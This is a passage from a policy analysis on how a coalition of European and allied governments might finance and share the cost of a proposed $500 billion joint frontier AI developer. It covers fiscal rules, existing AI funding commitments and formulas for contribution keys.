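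Bond investors respond to how a government will pay for its plans as well as to the amount. In September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields jumped, the Bank of England had to buy bonds to protect pension funds, and the prime minister, Liz Truss, resigned within weeks. In January 2026 the yield on Japan's 40-year bonds passed 4 per cent for the first time, after the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promised to suspend the sales tax on food. Britain's share of the project would be far smaller than the Truss tax cuts. But investors would still want to know where the money was coming from, and the government would be relying on a company with no product or revenue.

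They might also worry that a sharp reassessment of the returns on AI investment would reduce the value of the project's shares just when its owners were finding it harder to borrow. The IMF's October forecast lists such a reassessment among the main risks to the world economy, according to The Tribune's *IMF sounds alarm on mounting fiscal strains* (2026), and the IMF expects that it would tighten borrowing conditions.

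#### Budget rules

The EU's rules currently restrict its members more than the bond market does. Since a reform in 2024, each government agrees a path for its spending over four years, or seven if it also commits to reforms and investment. Countries with debt above 90 per cent of GDP must reduce it by an average of one percentage point a year. Countries with a deficit above 3 per cent of GDP can face a formal procedure that requires them to reduce it, and in 2024 the EU opened procedures against several countries, including France, Italy and Belgium. A government under such a procedure could pay for the project only by cutting other spending or raising taxes.

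Until 2028, EU fiscal rules let members exceed their agreed spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year if the extra money goes to defence. Germany and more than a dozen other countries have used this exception, though France and Italy had not applied by the end of 2025. The core coalition's whole annual bill, at 0.46 per cent of GDP, would fit within that limit. But funding a general-purpose AI developer is not obviously defence spending, and finance ministries in northern Europe would resist a definition loose enough to include it.

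Germany's constitution limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit after adjusting for the state of the economy) to 0.35 per cent of GDP. In March 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending from this limit and created a separate infrastructure fund. To pay for the project outside those exceptions, the government would need to find savings elsewhere, amend the constitution again with a two-thirds majority, or use a legal structure that counts the money as an investment in an asset.

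#### Who has room and who does not

Germany, South Korea and Australia have the most room to borrow, with debt between about 50 and 65 per cent of GDP. The Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark also have low debt. Canada's position is better than its debt of 111 per cent of GDP suggests, because that figure combines federal and provincial debt and excludes the large assets of the public pension funds. Mappr's figures show the ratio falling to 103.5 per cent by 2031.

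France has the least room in its budget of the large EU economies. In April the IMF expected French debt to reach 120.7 per cent of GDP in 2031. By October it expected 123.6 per cent, according to Newsbeast. At today's GDP, the difference is more than $100 billion. A French contribution in line with the size of its economy would be less than that, at about $47 billion over four years in the full coalition and $66 billion in the core. Voters and parliament also limit what France could pay. The Assembly brought down one prime minister over the budget in December 2024 and another in September 2025, after he proposed about €44 billion of savings.

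Italy has more debt than France but a smaller deficit, and bond investors are nervous about both Britain and Japan. High debt does not rule out contributing. Greece's debt was 146.6 per cent of GDP in 2025, but it runs a small budget surplus, and Newsbeast reports that the IMF expects its debt to fall to 111.1 per cent by 2031. Greece could probably pay its share more easily than France could.

France, Italy, Britain and Japan account for 39 per cent of the full coalition's GDP. If they paid nothing, $125 billion a year would be 0.55 per cent of the other members' combined GDP. For a core coalition without France and Italy, it would be 0.61 per cent. Those shares are still affordable, but Germany would have to pay far more than any other country, and its taxpayers would be covering for neighbours with an equal interest in the result.

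### What these governments have raised before

Leicht argues that the price is similar to what Germany has borrowed in special packages, and the totals are similar. The whole project would cost 1.3 per cent of one year's GDP in the full coalition and 1.9 per cent in the core, far less than governments spent on pandemic support. The IMF estimated in 2021 that this support, through extra spending and lost revenue, had cost about 6 per cent of GDP in South Korea, 10 per cent in France, 15 per cent in Germany, 17 per cent in Japan and 19 per cent in Britain.

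NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic fund, is the closest precedent for joint borrowing. In July 2020, EU leaders agreed to raise €750 billion, in 2018 prices, on the EU's credit. Countries had until the end of August 2026 to complete the promised reforms and investments, and the main payments end in December. Repayment runs from 2028 to 2058, and the Commission's proposal for the next EU budget sets aside about €24 billion a year for it. Even in an emergency, the fund took a year to make its first large payments. By Leicht's estimate, a similar delay would add roughly $200 billion to the project's cost.

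Governments acted more quickly when energy prices rose in 2022. Germany announced a shield of up to €200 billion that September, and EU governments together set aside well over €500 billion for households and companies. Much of the German money proved unnecessary because gas prices fell. Governments are subsidising energy again in 2026. Rodrigo Valdes, the IMF's head of fiscal affairs, said that subsidies and tax cuts to contain oil prices have cost governments about 0.5 per cent of GDP on average, according to Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026). At that rate, the full coalition would be spending about $190 billion, 1.5 times the project's annual cost.

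Germany's €500 billion infrastructure fund, worth roughly $585 billion, is larger than the project's whole price, but Germany is spreading it over twelve years, at about $49 billion a year. Within the core coalition, a German contribution in proportion to GDP would be about $25 billion a year, which would come on top of the fund and equal about half its annual spending. Two German economic institutes, ifo and IW, concluded in early 2026 that most of the money borrowed for the fund in 2025 had replaced spending from the ordinary budget instead of adding to it.

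Those precedents show that governments can find sums of this size within months when they want to, but they are weaker evidence that governments could do so now. In 2020 Germany could borrow for ten years at a negative interest rate, and central banks bought much of the new debt. Germany now pays around 3 per cent or more, and central banks are worried about inflation. Governments also have less room to borrow now partly because they spent so much then.

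Wage subsidies and energy rebates also went directly to voters, and some of that money returned to treasuries as tax. But much of the project's money would leave the coalition to buy hardware mostly designed in America and made in Taiwan. Only the $80 billion that Leicht would spend on keeping voters' support resembles the earlier programmes.

### Other claims on the same money

| Claim | Size | Status |
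|---|---|---|
| NATO defence target | 3.5% of GDP a year on core defence and 1.5% on related spending, by 2035 | Members agreed it in June 2025. Germany plans to reach 3.5% by 2029 |
| Defence in Asia | 2% of GDP in Japan, 3.5% in South Korea | Japan brought its target forward to the 2025 financial year. South Korea promised the increase in November 2025 without a fixed date |
| Ukraine | €90bn EU loan for 2026 and 2027 | EU leaders agreed it in December 2025, to be financed by joint borrowing. It covers about two-thirds of the estimated need for those years |
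| Ageing in the EU | From 24.4% of GDP in 2022 to 25.6% in 2070 | France has suspended its 2023 pension reform until 2028. Germany has guaranteed its pension level until 2031 |
| Japan's investments in the United States | $550bn by January 2029 | The two governments announced the first projects, worth about $36bn, in February 2026 |
| South Korea's investments in the United States | $350bn, of which $200bn in cash at no more than $20bn a year | Parliament passed the law setting up the investment vehicle in March 2026 |

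Defence is the largest new claim on public budgets. European NATO members and Canada spent about 2.3 per cent of GDP on it in 2025. Reaching 3.5 per cent would cost them more than $300 billion a year at today's GDP, over twice the price of the project. If both went ahead, finance ministries would need to fund them at the same time.

Spending on the AI project may also count towards NATO's spending target. The target's extra 1.5 per cent of GDP covers critical infrastructure, networks, innovation and the defence industry, and governments have interpreted it broadly. Italy, for example, considered counting a bridge to Sicily. A secure AI developer that served defence ministries would have a stronger case, and counting it would let a government meet part of an existing promise instead of making a new one. This would not provide any new money, but it could make the project easier to defend in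 a cabinet that had already accepted the target. It would help the European members and Canada, but not Australia, which is not in NATO.

The loan to Ukraine is small by comparison, at about $53 billion a year, and the politics behind it are more discouraging than its size. Leaders turned to joint borrowing only after they failed to agree on using frozen Russian assets, and Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia got an exemption from the cost. Governments would presumably be slower to borrow together for an AI company than for a war on the EU's border.

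Spending on ageing populations grows slowly but is very hard to reverse. The EU's projected increase of 1.2 percentage points of GDP is worth about $270 billion a year at today's prices, though it will take decades and will be much steeper in some countries than others. South Korea has low debt today but one of the fastest-ageing populations in the world, so it has good reasons to save some of its fiscal space for pensions.

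The promises to the United States affect only Japan and South Korea, and they support Leicht's doubts about both. Japan's $550 billion is more than the entire project would cost. Most of it will be loans and guarantees from state lenders, so it will burden the budget less than the total suggests, but it would still use up much of those lenders' capacity to take risk. The first group of projects includes a gas power station in Ohio, costing about $33 billion, to supply AI data centres, so Japan is already helping to pay for the American build-out. South Korea's cash commitment of up to $20 billion a year is about 0.9 per cent of its GDP, nearly three times what it would pay for the project if members contributed in proportion to GDP. Both governments accepted these terms to avoid higher tariffs, and both would have to consider whether Washington would raise tariffs again in response to a rival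 AI developer.

In 2025 the EU also pledged $600 billion of investment in the United States. It expects private companies to make the investments, and the Commission cannot order them to, so the pledge takes little from the core coalition's budgets.

Governments can cut almost none of this spending in the short run, yet the IMF called in October for advanced economies to urgently reduce spending, deficits and debt (AsiaOne, *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation*, 2026). Most of the coalition's finance ministers accept some version of that advice. The countries could still pay for the project. Germany, South Korea and Australia would mostly use spare borrowing capacity, while France, Italy, Britain and Japan would probably have to cut another programme or raise taxes.

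### Private savings

The coalition has plenty of private money. EU households save about €1.4 trillion a year and hold some €10 trillion in bank deposits. Canadian, Australian and Dutch pension funds and the main public pension funds of Japan and South Korea together hold roughly $9 trillion. Investing 1 per cent of that in the project would provide about $90 billion, or 18 per cent of the cost. One per cent of the Canadian, Australian and Dutch funds alone, which would be available to the core coalition, is closer to $65 billion.

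Even 1 per cent would be a very large bet on one unproven company, and the managers of these funds have a legal duty to their pensioners. They can already buy shares in profitable companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft or Alphabet. The savings are also in use. Banks lend deposits to home buyers and businesses, and pension funds hold a great deal of government debt. If pension funds sold bonds to buy shares in the project, governments would have to offer other investors a higher yield.

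Europe lacks investors who will risk large sums on young companies. Atomico, a venture capital firm, estimated that European technology companies raised about $44 billion in 2025. The project would need nearly three times that every year. Leicht expects governments to pay most of the cost because he thinks capital markets outside the United States are too shallow, and that the coalition's combined venture markets could not support a project of this size. He hopes that established industrial companies, which have cash and want a stake in AI, might contribute in return for exclusive access or models adapted to their needs, but he advises governments not to count on it.

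His conclusion is probably right for the first four years, though shallow markets are only part of the reason. American developers can raise private money because their revenue is growing fast, but the project would have no revenue until it had a model to sell. Pension funds might lend to it sooner if governments guaranteed the loans, but taxpayers would still bear the loss if the project failed.

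## What these governments have committed so far

Every member of the full coalition has announced money for AI since 2024, and some of the totals sound close to Leicht's. The European Commission announced €200 billion in February 2025, and its president said in November 2026 that Europe needed at least €500 billion. Very little of either sum is public money that a finance ministry could put into a joint developer.

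### How to read a funding announcement

Governments often announce the same money twice. In its November 2025 federal budget, Canada promised C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from funds the government had already set aside, so only about C$126 million was new.

A total may also include money from other investors, which is usually what officials mean when they promise to "mobilise" a sum. Under its TechEU programme, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, plans to commit €70 billion between 2025 and 2027 and to mobilise a total of €250 billion. It is counting on about €2.60 from its partners for every euro of its own. Some of those partners would probably have invested anyway.

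How much a commitment costs a government also depends on its form. A grant is gone once it is paid, a loan should come back with interest, and a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower defaults. South Korea's National Growth Fund is worth ₩150 trillion over five years, or roughly $100 billion, a fifth of the cost of Leicht's project. It will cost the Korean budget far less than that, because about half the money is private and the fund mostly lends and buys shares.

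Some contributions are computing time that has been given a monetary value. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) describes a €107 million pilot that includes €600 million of access to "AI gigafactories", the EU's planned large data centres. The access figure exceeds the pilot's total because the two figures measure different things. The EU had not yet chosen a site for any gigafactory, and anyone adding up its AI spending could easily count the €600 million twice, the second time as infrastructure spending.

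Other large figures are forecasts of economic benefits. At a Paris conference in December 2026, eight companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, presented joint projects. The French presidency said these projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The actual investment presented was a little over €3 billion, in about 30 projects from 80 companies.

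A signed contract is much better evidence of commitment. European public bodies have awarded the French manufacturer Bull a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer due in Finland in the second half of 2027, according to HotHardware's *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*. The contract is worth about a third of one per cent of what Leicht's project would cost in a year.

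### The EU's €200 billion

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris. The initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion of investment, including a €20 billion fund for gigafactories (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025).

Private investors account for €150 billion of the total. Twenty large companies, investment firms and startups, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, planned to invest that much over five years, according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). Warso (2026), in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, points out that the investors made this conditional on simpler, more business-friendly regulation. She also asks whether they would have invested the money anyway, since venture investment in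 European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025.

That suspicion is reasonable, but nobody can test it without knowing what the investors would otherwise have done. The pledge is €30 billion a year, twice the venture money that European AI companies raised in 2025. If investors honour it in full, some of the money will have to go into things other than venture funding, such as data centres and company takeovers. The pledge is also not binding, so a finance ministry should count it as zero when calculating public commitments.

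The remaining €50 billion is the Commission's part. Warso describes it as money from programmes that the EU had agreed long before the summit, probably with some national contributions. The Commission itself said at the launch that the initial funding would come from existing programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for infrastructure, and that member states could add money from their regional development funds.

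The Commission had little choice but to move existing money, because the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and the Commission cannot raise more on its own. Warso accepts that this was a real decision with real effects. But it shows only that the EU would rather spend existing money on AI than on something else, and it is not evidence that governments would agree to pay more for a joint developer.

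In December 2018 the European Commission set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI from the EU's 2021–2027 budget. In April 2026 it said it had earmarked €1 billion for calls to encourage the use of AI, mostly from two programmes in that budget. Individual calls are smaller. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reported a January round worth just over €307 million for AI and related technologies, including robotics and advanced materials. The total is hard to establish, and *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU funding, has whole sections on the problems with the data.

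### Seven gigafactories

The gigafactories are the EU's largest AI project and the closest it has come to buying compute on Leicht's scale. The EU originally planned four or five, but in July 2026 the Commission opened a call for seven, which it wants running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The Commission expects to mobilise around €30 billion (about $35 billion) for them.

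Public money makes up about a third of the €30 billion planned for the EU's seven AI gigafactories. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* puts it at €10 billion and reports that up to four of the projects could each receive as much as €500 million from the EU. According to w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*, the EU would pay each of them €100 million in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Much of the remaining public money would presumably come from the 18 member states that have joined the purchasing agreement. The European Investment Bank may add loans.

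Private consortia will design, finance, build and run the sites, which the governments will not own. The EU and the member states will buy some of the computing capacity, and this guaranteed customer makes it easier for the consortia to borrow. Poland, for example, has promised to buy €100 million of capacity to attract an investment of more than 10 billion złoty (roughly €2.3 billion), according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa buduje potęgę AI. Polska chce inwestycji wartej ponad 10 mld zł* (2026).

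The European Investment Bank said in 2025 that each site would run on about 100,000 advanced chips, or 700,000 across seven sites. At Leicht's price of $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, €30 billion would pay for only 350,000 to 380,000. So the sites will either start at about half the planned size or need far more private money than the Commission expects to raise. Even all 700,000 chips would be less than a quarter of what Leicht's project needs. Startups, universities, companies and public agencies would also share them, but a frontier developer needs a large block of chips to itself for months at a time.

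Germany announced a separate arrangement with Nvidia on 19 October 2026. The investment is reportedly between €100 million and €1 billion, enough for about 1,000 to 13,000 chips at Leicht's price. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) described such a deal as sensible but no substitute for Europe's own hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specialised applications.

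The EU has also chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission says the design should put the model at the forefront of global capabilities. Governments have made similar claims about projects with much smaller budgets than Leicht's, so this claim is weak evidence that the money would be enough.

### The €500 billion estimate

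EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Von der Leyen told them that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment for "tech sovereignty" and that the Commission would follow up with a financing proposal, according to The Brussels Times. The leaders agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027.

The Commission's figure is about $585 billion at current exchange rates, and its similarity to Leicht's $500 billion is a coincidence. It covers chip manufacturing as well as computing capacity and advanced models, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). Because chip factories are expensive, a coalition could spend the whole sum without training a frontier model. The figure is an estimate of the investment needed, and private investors would presumably provide much of it. Neither report gives a period for the spending.

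Still, the estimate matters politically, because a finance minister who proposed a joint developer would no longer be the first to raise a figure in the hundreds of billions. But the project would compete for the same money with chip factories, which can bring jobs to particular regions and already have established companies lobbying for them.

The Commission is also preparing a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy shares in companies and projects in AI, semiconductors and space connectivity. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026), an article on a small business site, puts the fund at €50 billion and notes that it depends on private money. Gupta argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on investors. If he is right, the gigafactories' purchase agreements are more likely to succeed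 than the fund. But a joint developer would require something close to share purchases from its members, so the fund could one day channel EU money into such a project.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission, launched a joint AI laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as a pooling of public computing capacity and private investment. Of everything these governments have funded, EFAI is the closest in form to Leicht's proposal, because several states would jointly support a single research organisation.

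The Lebanese news site Libnanews reports that the French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million of this over five years. The founding partners include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the IT arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. They will contribute cash, computing time and engineering support. The announcement does not break down the total by company or state how much cash the laboratory will receive.

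Spread evenly, €800 million is about $190 million a year, or 0.15 per cent of the annual cost of Leicht's project. The contribution's value to the laboratory will depend partly on how the companies price their own chips and engineers' time. AMD also has a commercial reason to take part, since researchers who learn to use its chips may later buy them.

The governments would contribute computing time, and are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a GPU-hour is one such chip running for an hour. The annual total is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year, or 0.4 per cent of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan.

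The governments' hours would still be worth about as much as the companies' contribution, since owning and running 11,400 chips would cost about $200 million a year at the costs and power needs used earlier for American data centres. But the governments have not said which machines they would use or how they would divide the hours between them. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, linked by fast connections. If the laboratory received its hours in small portions on seven countries' supercomputers, it could run many modest experiments but could not train a large model.

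EFAI has a different aim from Leicht's project. According to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, it will develop technology that goes beyond today's large language models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier models. EFAI's researchers plan to work on models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. It will be a non-profit, and its founders want it to publish openly and perhaps produce startups. Spending a hundred times more on EFAI would not give the coalition a replacement for Fable 5 unless the laboratory also changed its purpose.

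EFAI's timetable is a useful guide to how quickly governments act. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that France, Germany and the Commission had announced a "European Frontier AI initiative" in November 2025 and planned to launch it in late March 2026. This seems to have been the forerunner of EFAI. If so, EFAI launched about eight months late, and its laboratory will not start work until the second quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the announcement. The project has a small fraction of Leicht's budget and lacks his urgency.

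### Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia

Britain's 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan over about four years, including up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. The government has also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. The largest sum promised to Britain came from US companies led by Microsoft, which pledged £31 billion of investment in September 2025. Much of that will pay for data centres that serve the American developers' own models.

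Canada announced a C$2.4 billion package in 2024, including C$2 billion for computing. New money in the 2025 budget brings the total to about C$2.5 billion over five years. Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 listed more than A$460 million in funding already available or committed, and the government added about A$30 million for an AI safety institute. Both countries are in Leicht's core coalition, and each would have to increase its AI spending many times over to pay a share in proportion to its economy.

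Japan and South Korea spend far more. Japan promised more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI by the 2030 financial year, about ¥6 trillion of it in subsidies and contracts and the rest in investments and guarantees. Its industry ministry's budget for the 2026 financial year included about ¥1.23 trillion for the two sectors, of which roughly ¥390 billion was for domestic AI models, data and robotics. Japanese newspapers also reported in late 2025 that the government planned to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new company that would build a large domestic model. Japan would then compete with a joint project for some of the staff and chips it needed.

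South Korea tripled its AI budget to ₩9.9 trillion (about $6.8 billion) for 2026. This is 0.3 per cent of its GDP, almost exactly the share that Leicht's project would require from the full coalition. South Korea is the only member whose government has shown it will spend at this rate on AI. But it is spending the money on its own chips, companies and factories, and would have to be persuaded to send a similar amount abroad.

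### Public money against $125 billion a year

The table below converts these commitments into dollars a year, assuming that the EU spreads its multi-year sums over five years and Australia over four. The lower EU figure combines €1 billion a year of programme funding with the €10 billion of public money for gigafactories, and the higher one counts InvestAI's €50 billion in full. The table omits EFAI because its governments have offered computing time but no stated amount of cash.

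The EU figures leave out national budgets, which would raise the total, though some of that money would go to the same gigafactories. Warso cites a much larger estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which implies about €64 billion of public spending in 2023 on putting AI to use across the EU. That would be more than half the project's annual cost, but the money pays for AI in public services and other existing activities, and governments could not simply redirect it to a developer.

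Newer budgets may have raised the figures for the other five countries. Even if all five had doubled their spending, the full coalition would spend at most about $44 billion a year, roughly a third of what the project needs. Governments have also already assigned nearly all of this money to specific purposes.

| Member | Public money counted | $bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Programme funding and gigafactories, or InvestAI's €50bn | 3.5–11.7 |
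| United Kingdom | £2bn over four years, or £2.75bn with the Edinburgh supercomputer | 0.7–0.9 |
| Canada | About C$2.5bn over five years | 0.4 |
| Japan | ¥390bn for AI in the 2026 financial year, or ¥1.23tn with chips | 2.5–7.9 |
| South Korea | ₩9.9tn in 2026 | 6.8 |
| Australia | About A$490m | 0.1 |
| **Full coalition** | | **14–28** |
| **Core coalition** | EU, Canada and Australia | **4–12** |
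| **Committed to a joint frontier developer** | | **0** |
| **Cost of Leicht's project** | | **125** |

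## Dividing the bill

Governments that agreed to build the project would still have to agree on how to divide the cost. Japan's share of $500 billion could be $37 billion, $57 billion or $69 billion, depending on which of three reasonable formulas the members chose. International organisations use several kinds of formula, called contribution keys, and each favours some members over others. Every member also has a reason to let the others pay.

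### Free-riding

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and Zeckhauser explained why NATO members paid such unequal shares. An alliance's defence is a collective good. If it deters an attacker, it protects members that paid little as well as those that paid a lot, and protecting one more country usually costs little. Each government therefore considers only the benefit to its own country when deciding whether to spend more.

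If another $1 billion of defence would be worth $900 million to a large member of an alliance and $300 million to a small one, neither will buy it alone, although it is worth $1.2 billion to them together. The alliance ends up with too little defence. The large member also pays a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit, because it keeps buying defence after the small one has all it wants for free.

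In the 1964 figures that Olson and Zeckhauser used, the United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Without the United States, the correlation falls to 0.36, which is too weak to rule out chance with 13 countries.

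That matters because no member of the project would be as dominant as the United States was in NATO when its economy was more than six times the size of Germany's. Germany's economy is now only about a quarter larger than Japan's. If the theory is right, the main risk is that every member pays too little, unless the EU acts as a single member with 60 per cent of the coalition's GDP.

The usual remedy is to fix each country's percentage in advance. NATO members did this for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, and the smaller members paid a larger share of their income than the big ones did. A country that pays 10 per cent of every item gets ten dollars' worth of facilities for each dollar it spends, so it has less reason to hold back. This evidence is imperfect, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and the host countries eventually owned them. But a contribution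 key works in the same way, and governments that agree to one can no longer quietly underpay, so they can only choose whether to join.

#### Can the members shut out countries that do not pay?

The free-rider argument is weaker for an AI model than for defence, because the owner can refuse access. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed how quickly a developer can do that. A country that wanted to use the project's model would have to pay for it in some way.

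Some benefits would reach countries that paid nothing. If the project succeeded, the US government would gain less by restricting access to American models, and American developers might cut their prices. Britain and Japan would benefit from both effects even if they didn't join.

Refusing a country access would also hurt the members. Abecassis and colleagues point out that training costs do not depend on how many people use a model. Turning a country away would therefore save only the cost of inference, and the project would lose a customer it badly needed. Members might find it hard to refuse an ally under cyberattack. If the EU paid from its common budget, companies in all 27 countries would presumably expect access, even if their own governments opposed the project.

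So members would probably charge outsiders more instead of excluding them. Leicht suggests charging late joiners more, and giving outside funders access one level below the members' and no full vote. The Centre for Future Generations made a similar proposal in its second report. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that full members pay substantially more than partial members, and that only full members get votes and access to the most sensitive models.

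The price of joining late would have to be very high to stop governments from waiting. Britain's share of the $500 billion, in proportion to GDP, is about $57 billion. A British government that waited would pay only if the project succeeded. If the chance of success were one in two, members would have to charge it about $113 billion to make waiting as expensive, on average, as joining at the start. If the chance were one in four, they would have to charge $226 billion. These figures leave out interest and any harm to Britain from going without the model in the meantime. Few finance ministries would believe that members would insist on such a price once they had a model to sell.

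Countries also contribute more when they get something for themselves. Portugal was one of NATO's poorest members in 1964 but spent 7.7 per cent of its national product on defence, largely because it was fighting to keep its African colonies. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later work that builds such national benefits into the theory. In a joint AI project, these benefits would be data centres, contracts and jobs, and finance ministers would probably bargain over them as hard as over the cost-sharing formula.

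### Keys in use

CERN charges its members in proportion to net national income, which is what a country's residents earn after allowing for wear on its buildings and machines. CERN uses a version that leaves out taxes on products, according to its *2011 Budget* (2010). Income is a fairer base than GDP for a country like Ireland, whose GDP includes large profits that belong to foreign companies. Germany's share for 2026 is 20.4 per cent, Britain's is 15.1 per cent and France's is 13.0 per cent, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. The formula has lasted partly because the sums are small. Members pay a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs (roughly $1.5 billion) a year, and the AI project would cost about 80 times as much.

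The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, bases its members' shares on the European Central Bank's capital key. That key gives equal weight to a country's share of population and of GDP, and the bank updates it every five years, according to Agence Europe's *Governing Council proceeds with regular five-yearly adjustment to ECB's capital key*. Counting population raises poorer countries' shares, so the ESM gives a 12-year discount to members whose GDP per head was below 75 per cent of the EU average when they joined. The ESM's *Amended Articles 8(1) and 8(2) of the Treaty* (2026) lists Germany's share as 26.7 per cent and France's as 20.1 per cent. Germany pays a third more than France into the ESM, compared with 58 per cent more at CERN.

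The International Monetary Fund (IMF) explains that each member's quota determines how much it must provide, how much it can borrow and most of its voting power. The formula that guides quotas weights GDP at 50 per cent, openness to trade and finance at 30 per cent, economic variability at 15 per cent and currency reserves at 5 per cent, according to the IMF's glossary. The formula then slightly narrows the gap between large and small members.

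Countries compete to pay more into the IMF because a larger quota brings more votes, so the shares are very hard to change. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that members last set them in 2010 and that they no longer match the formula's results. In 2023 the members approved a 50 per cent increase in every quota, which left the balance of votes unchanged. Powerful members do not want to give up their share, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), and Japan still has a slightly larger share than China. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* that the 2023 increase was still waiting for approval from the US Congress in April 2026.

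Intelsat, the satellite organisation that governments set up in 1964, tied payment to use. Under its 1971 agreements (Intelsat, 1971), each member held an investment share that depended mainly on how much of the satellite capacity it used. Members supplied capital in proportion to their shares and later got it back, plus compensation for the use of their money. According to the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, votes on the board equalled the part of the share that came from use.

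Dividing costs by use is attractive for a product that members buy, so it would suit the project's inference costs. It is a poor guide to who should pay for training, because nobody would know how much each country would use the model until it existed. Intelsat's founders got round this problem by starting from forecasts of telephone traffic, which were far easier to make than forecasts of demand for AI.

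Intelsat also shows the danger of leaving a funding formula open. Governments turned it into a private company in 2001 and kept a small public body, ITSO, to protect service to poorer countries. The contract required the two sides to negotiate ITSO's funding in good faith, based on ITSO's spending in its first year. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complains that the company refused to use that figure and paid much less. He is an interested party, but the wording did leave the company room to do this.

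### Three ways to divide $500 billion

The simplest key is GDP, where each member's share is its GDP divided by the coalition's:

share = GDP ÷ total GDP

Germany's GDP of $5.47 trillion is 14.5 per cent of the full coalition's $37.8 trillion, so Germany would pay $72 billion over four years. The second key copies the European Central Bank's:

share = ½ × (GDP ÷ total GDP) + ½ × (population ÷ total population)

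The third gives relief to countries with high debt. It divides each member's GDP by one plus its debt ratio, and then shares out the cost in proportion to the result:

adjusted GDP = GDP ÷ (1 + debt ÷ GDP)

share = adjusted GDP ÷ total adjusted GDP

A country with no debt would pay on its whole GDP, and a country whose debt equalled its GDP would pay on half of its GDP. This is only one way to adjust for debt, and no organisation uses this exact formula.

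The table applies all three to the full coalition. The GDP and debt figures are the ones used earlier to estimate what the countries could pay. The defence budgets are approximate and come from NATO's estimates for 2025 or recent national budgets.

| Full coalition | GDP ($bn over four years) | GDP and population ($bn over four years) | GDP adjusted for debt ($bn over four years) | Defence budget ($bn a year) |
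|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 298 | 296 | 312 | ~430 |
| – Germany | 72 | 64 | 83 | ~94 |
| – France | 47 | 46 | 41 | ~67 |
| – Italy | 36 | 37 | 28 | ~49 |
| – Other 24 members | 143 | 149 | 161 | ~220 |
| United Kingdom | 57 | 51 | 52 | ~91 |
| Canada | 30 | 29 | 27 | ~44 |
| Japan | 57 | 69 | 37 | ~58 |
| South Korea | 30 | 32 | 36 | ~45 |
| Australia | 28 | 23 | 35 | ~38 |

The choice of key matters most to Japan, because it has a large population, a weak currency and the highest debt. Canada would pay about the same under any of the keys. Germany would pay $19 billion less under the population key than under the debt-adjusted one, and Australia $12 billion less. Both could fairly say that the debt adjustment penalises them for having borrowed less. The adjustment also uses gross debt, which favours Japan and Canada because it ignores their large financial assets.

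Under the GDP key, most members would pay the equivalent of 16 to 19 per cent of their defence budget each year. Japan would pay about 25 per cent, because it spends a smaller share of its GDP on defence.

Without Britain, Japan and South Korea, the same $500 billion falls on the core coalition:

| Core coalition | GDP ($bn over four years) | Rise under the GDP key ($bn) | GDP and population ($bn over four years) | GDP adjusted for debt ($bn over four years) | Yearly payment under the GDP key (% of defence budget) |
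|---|---|---|---|---|---|
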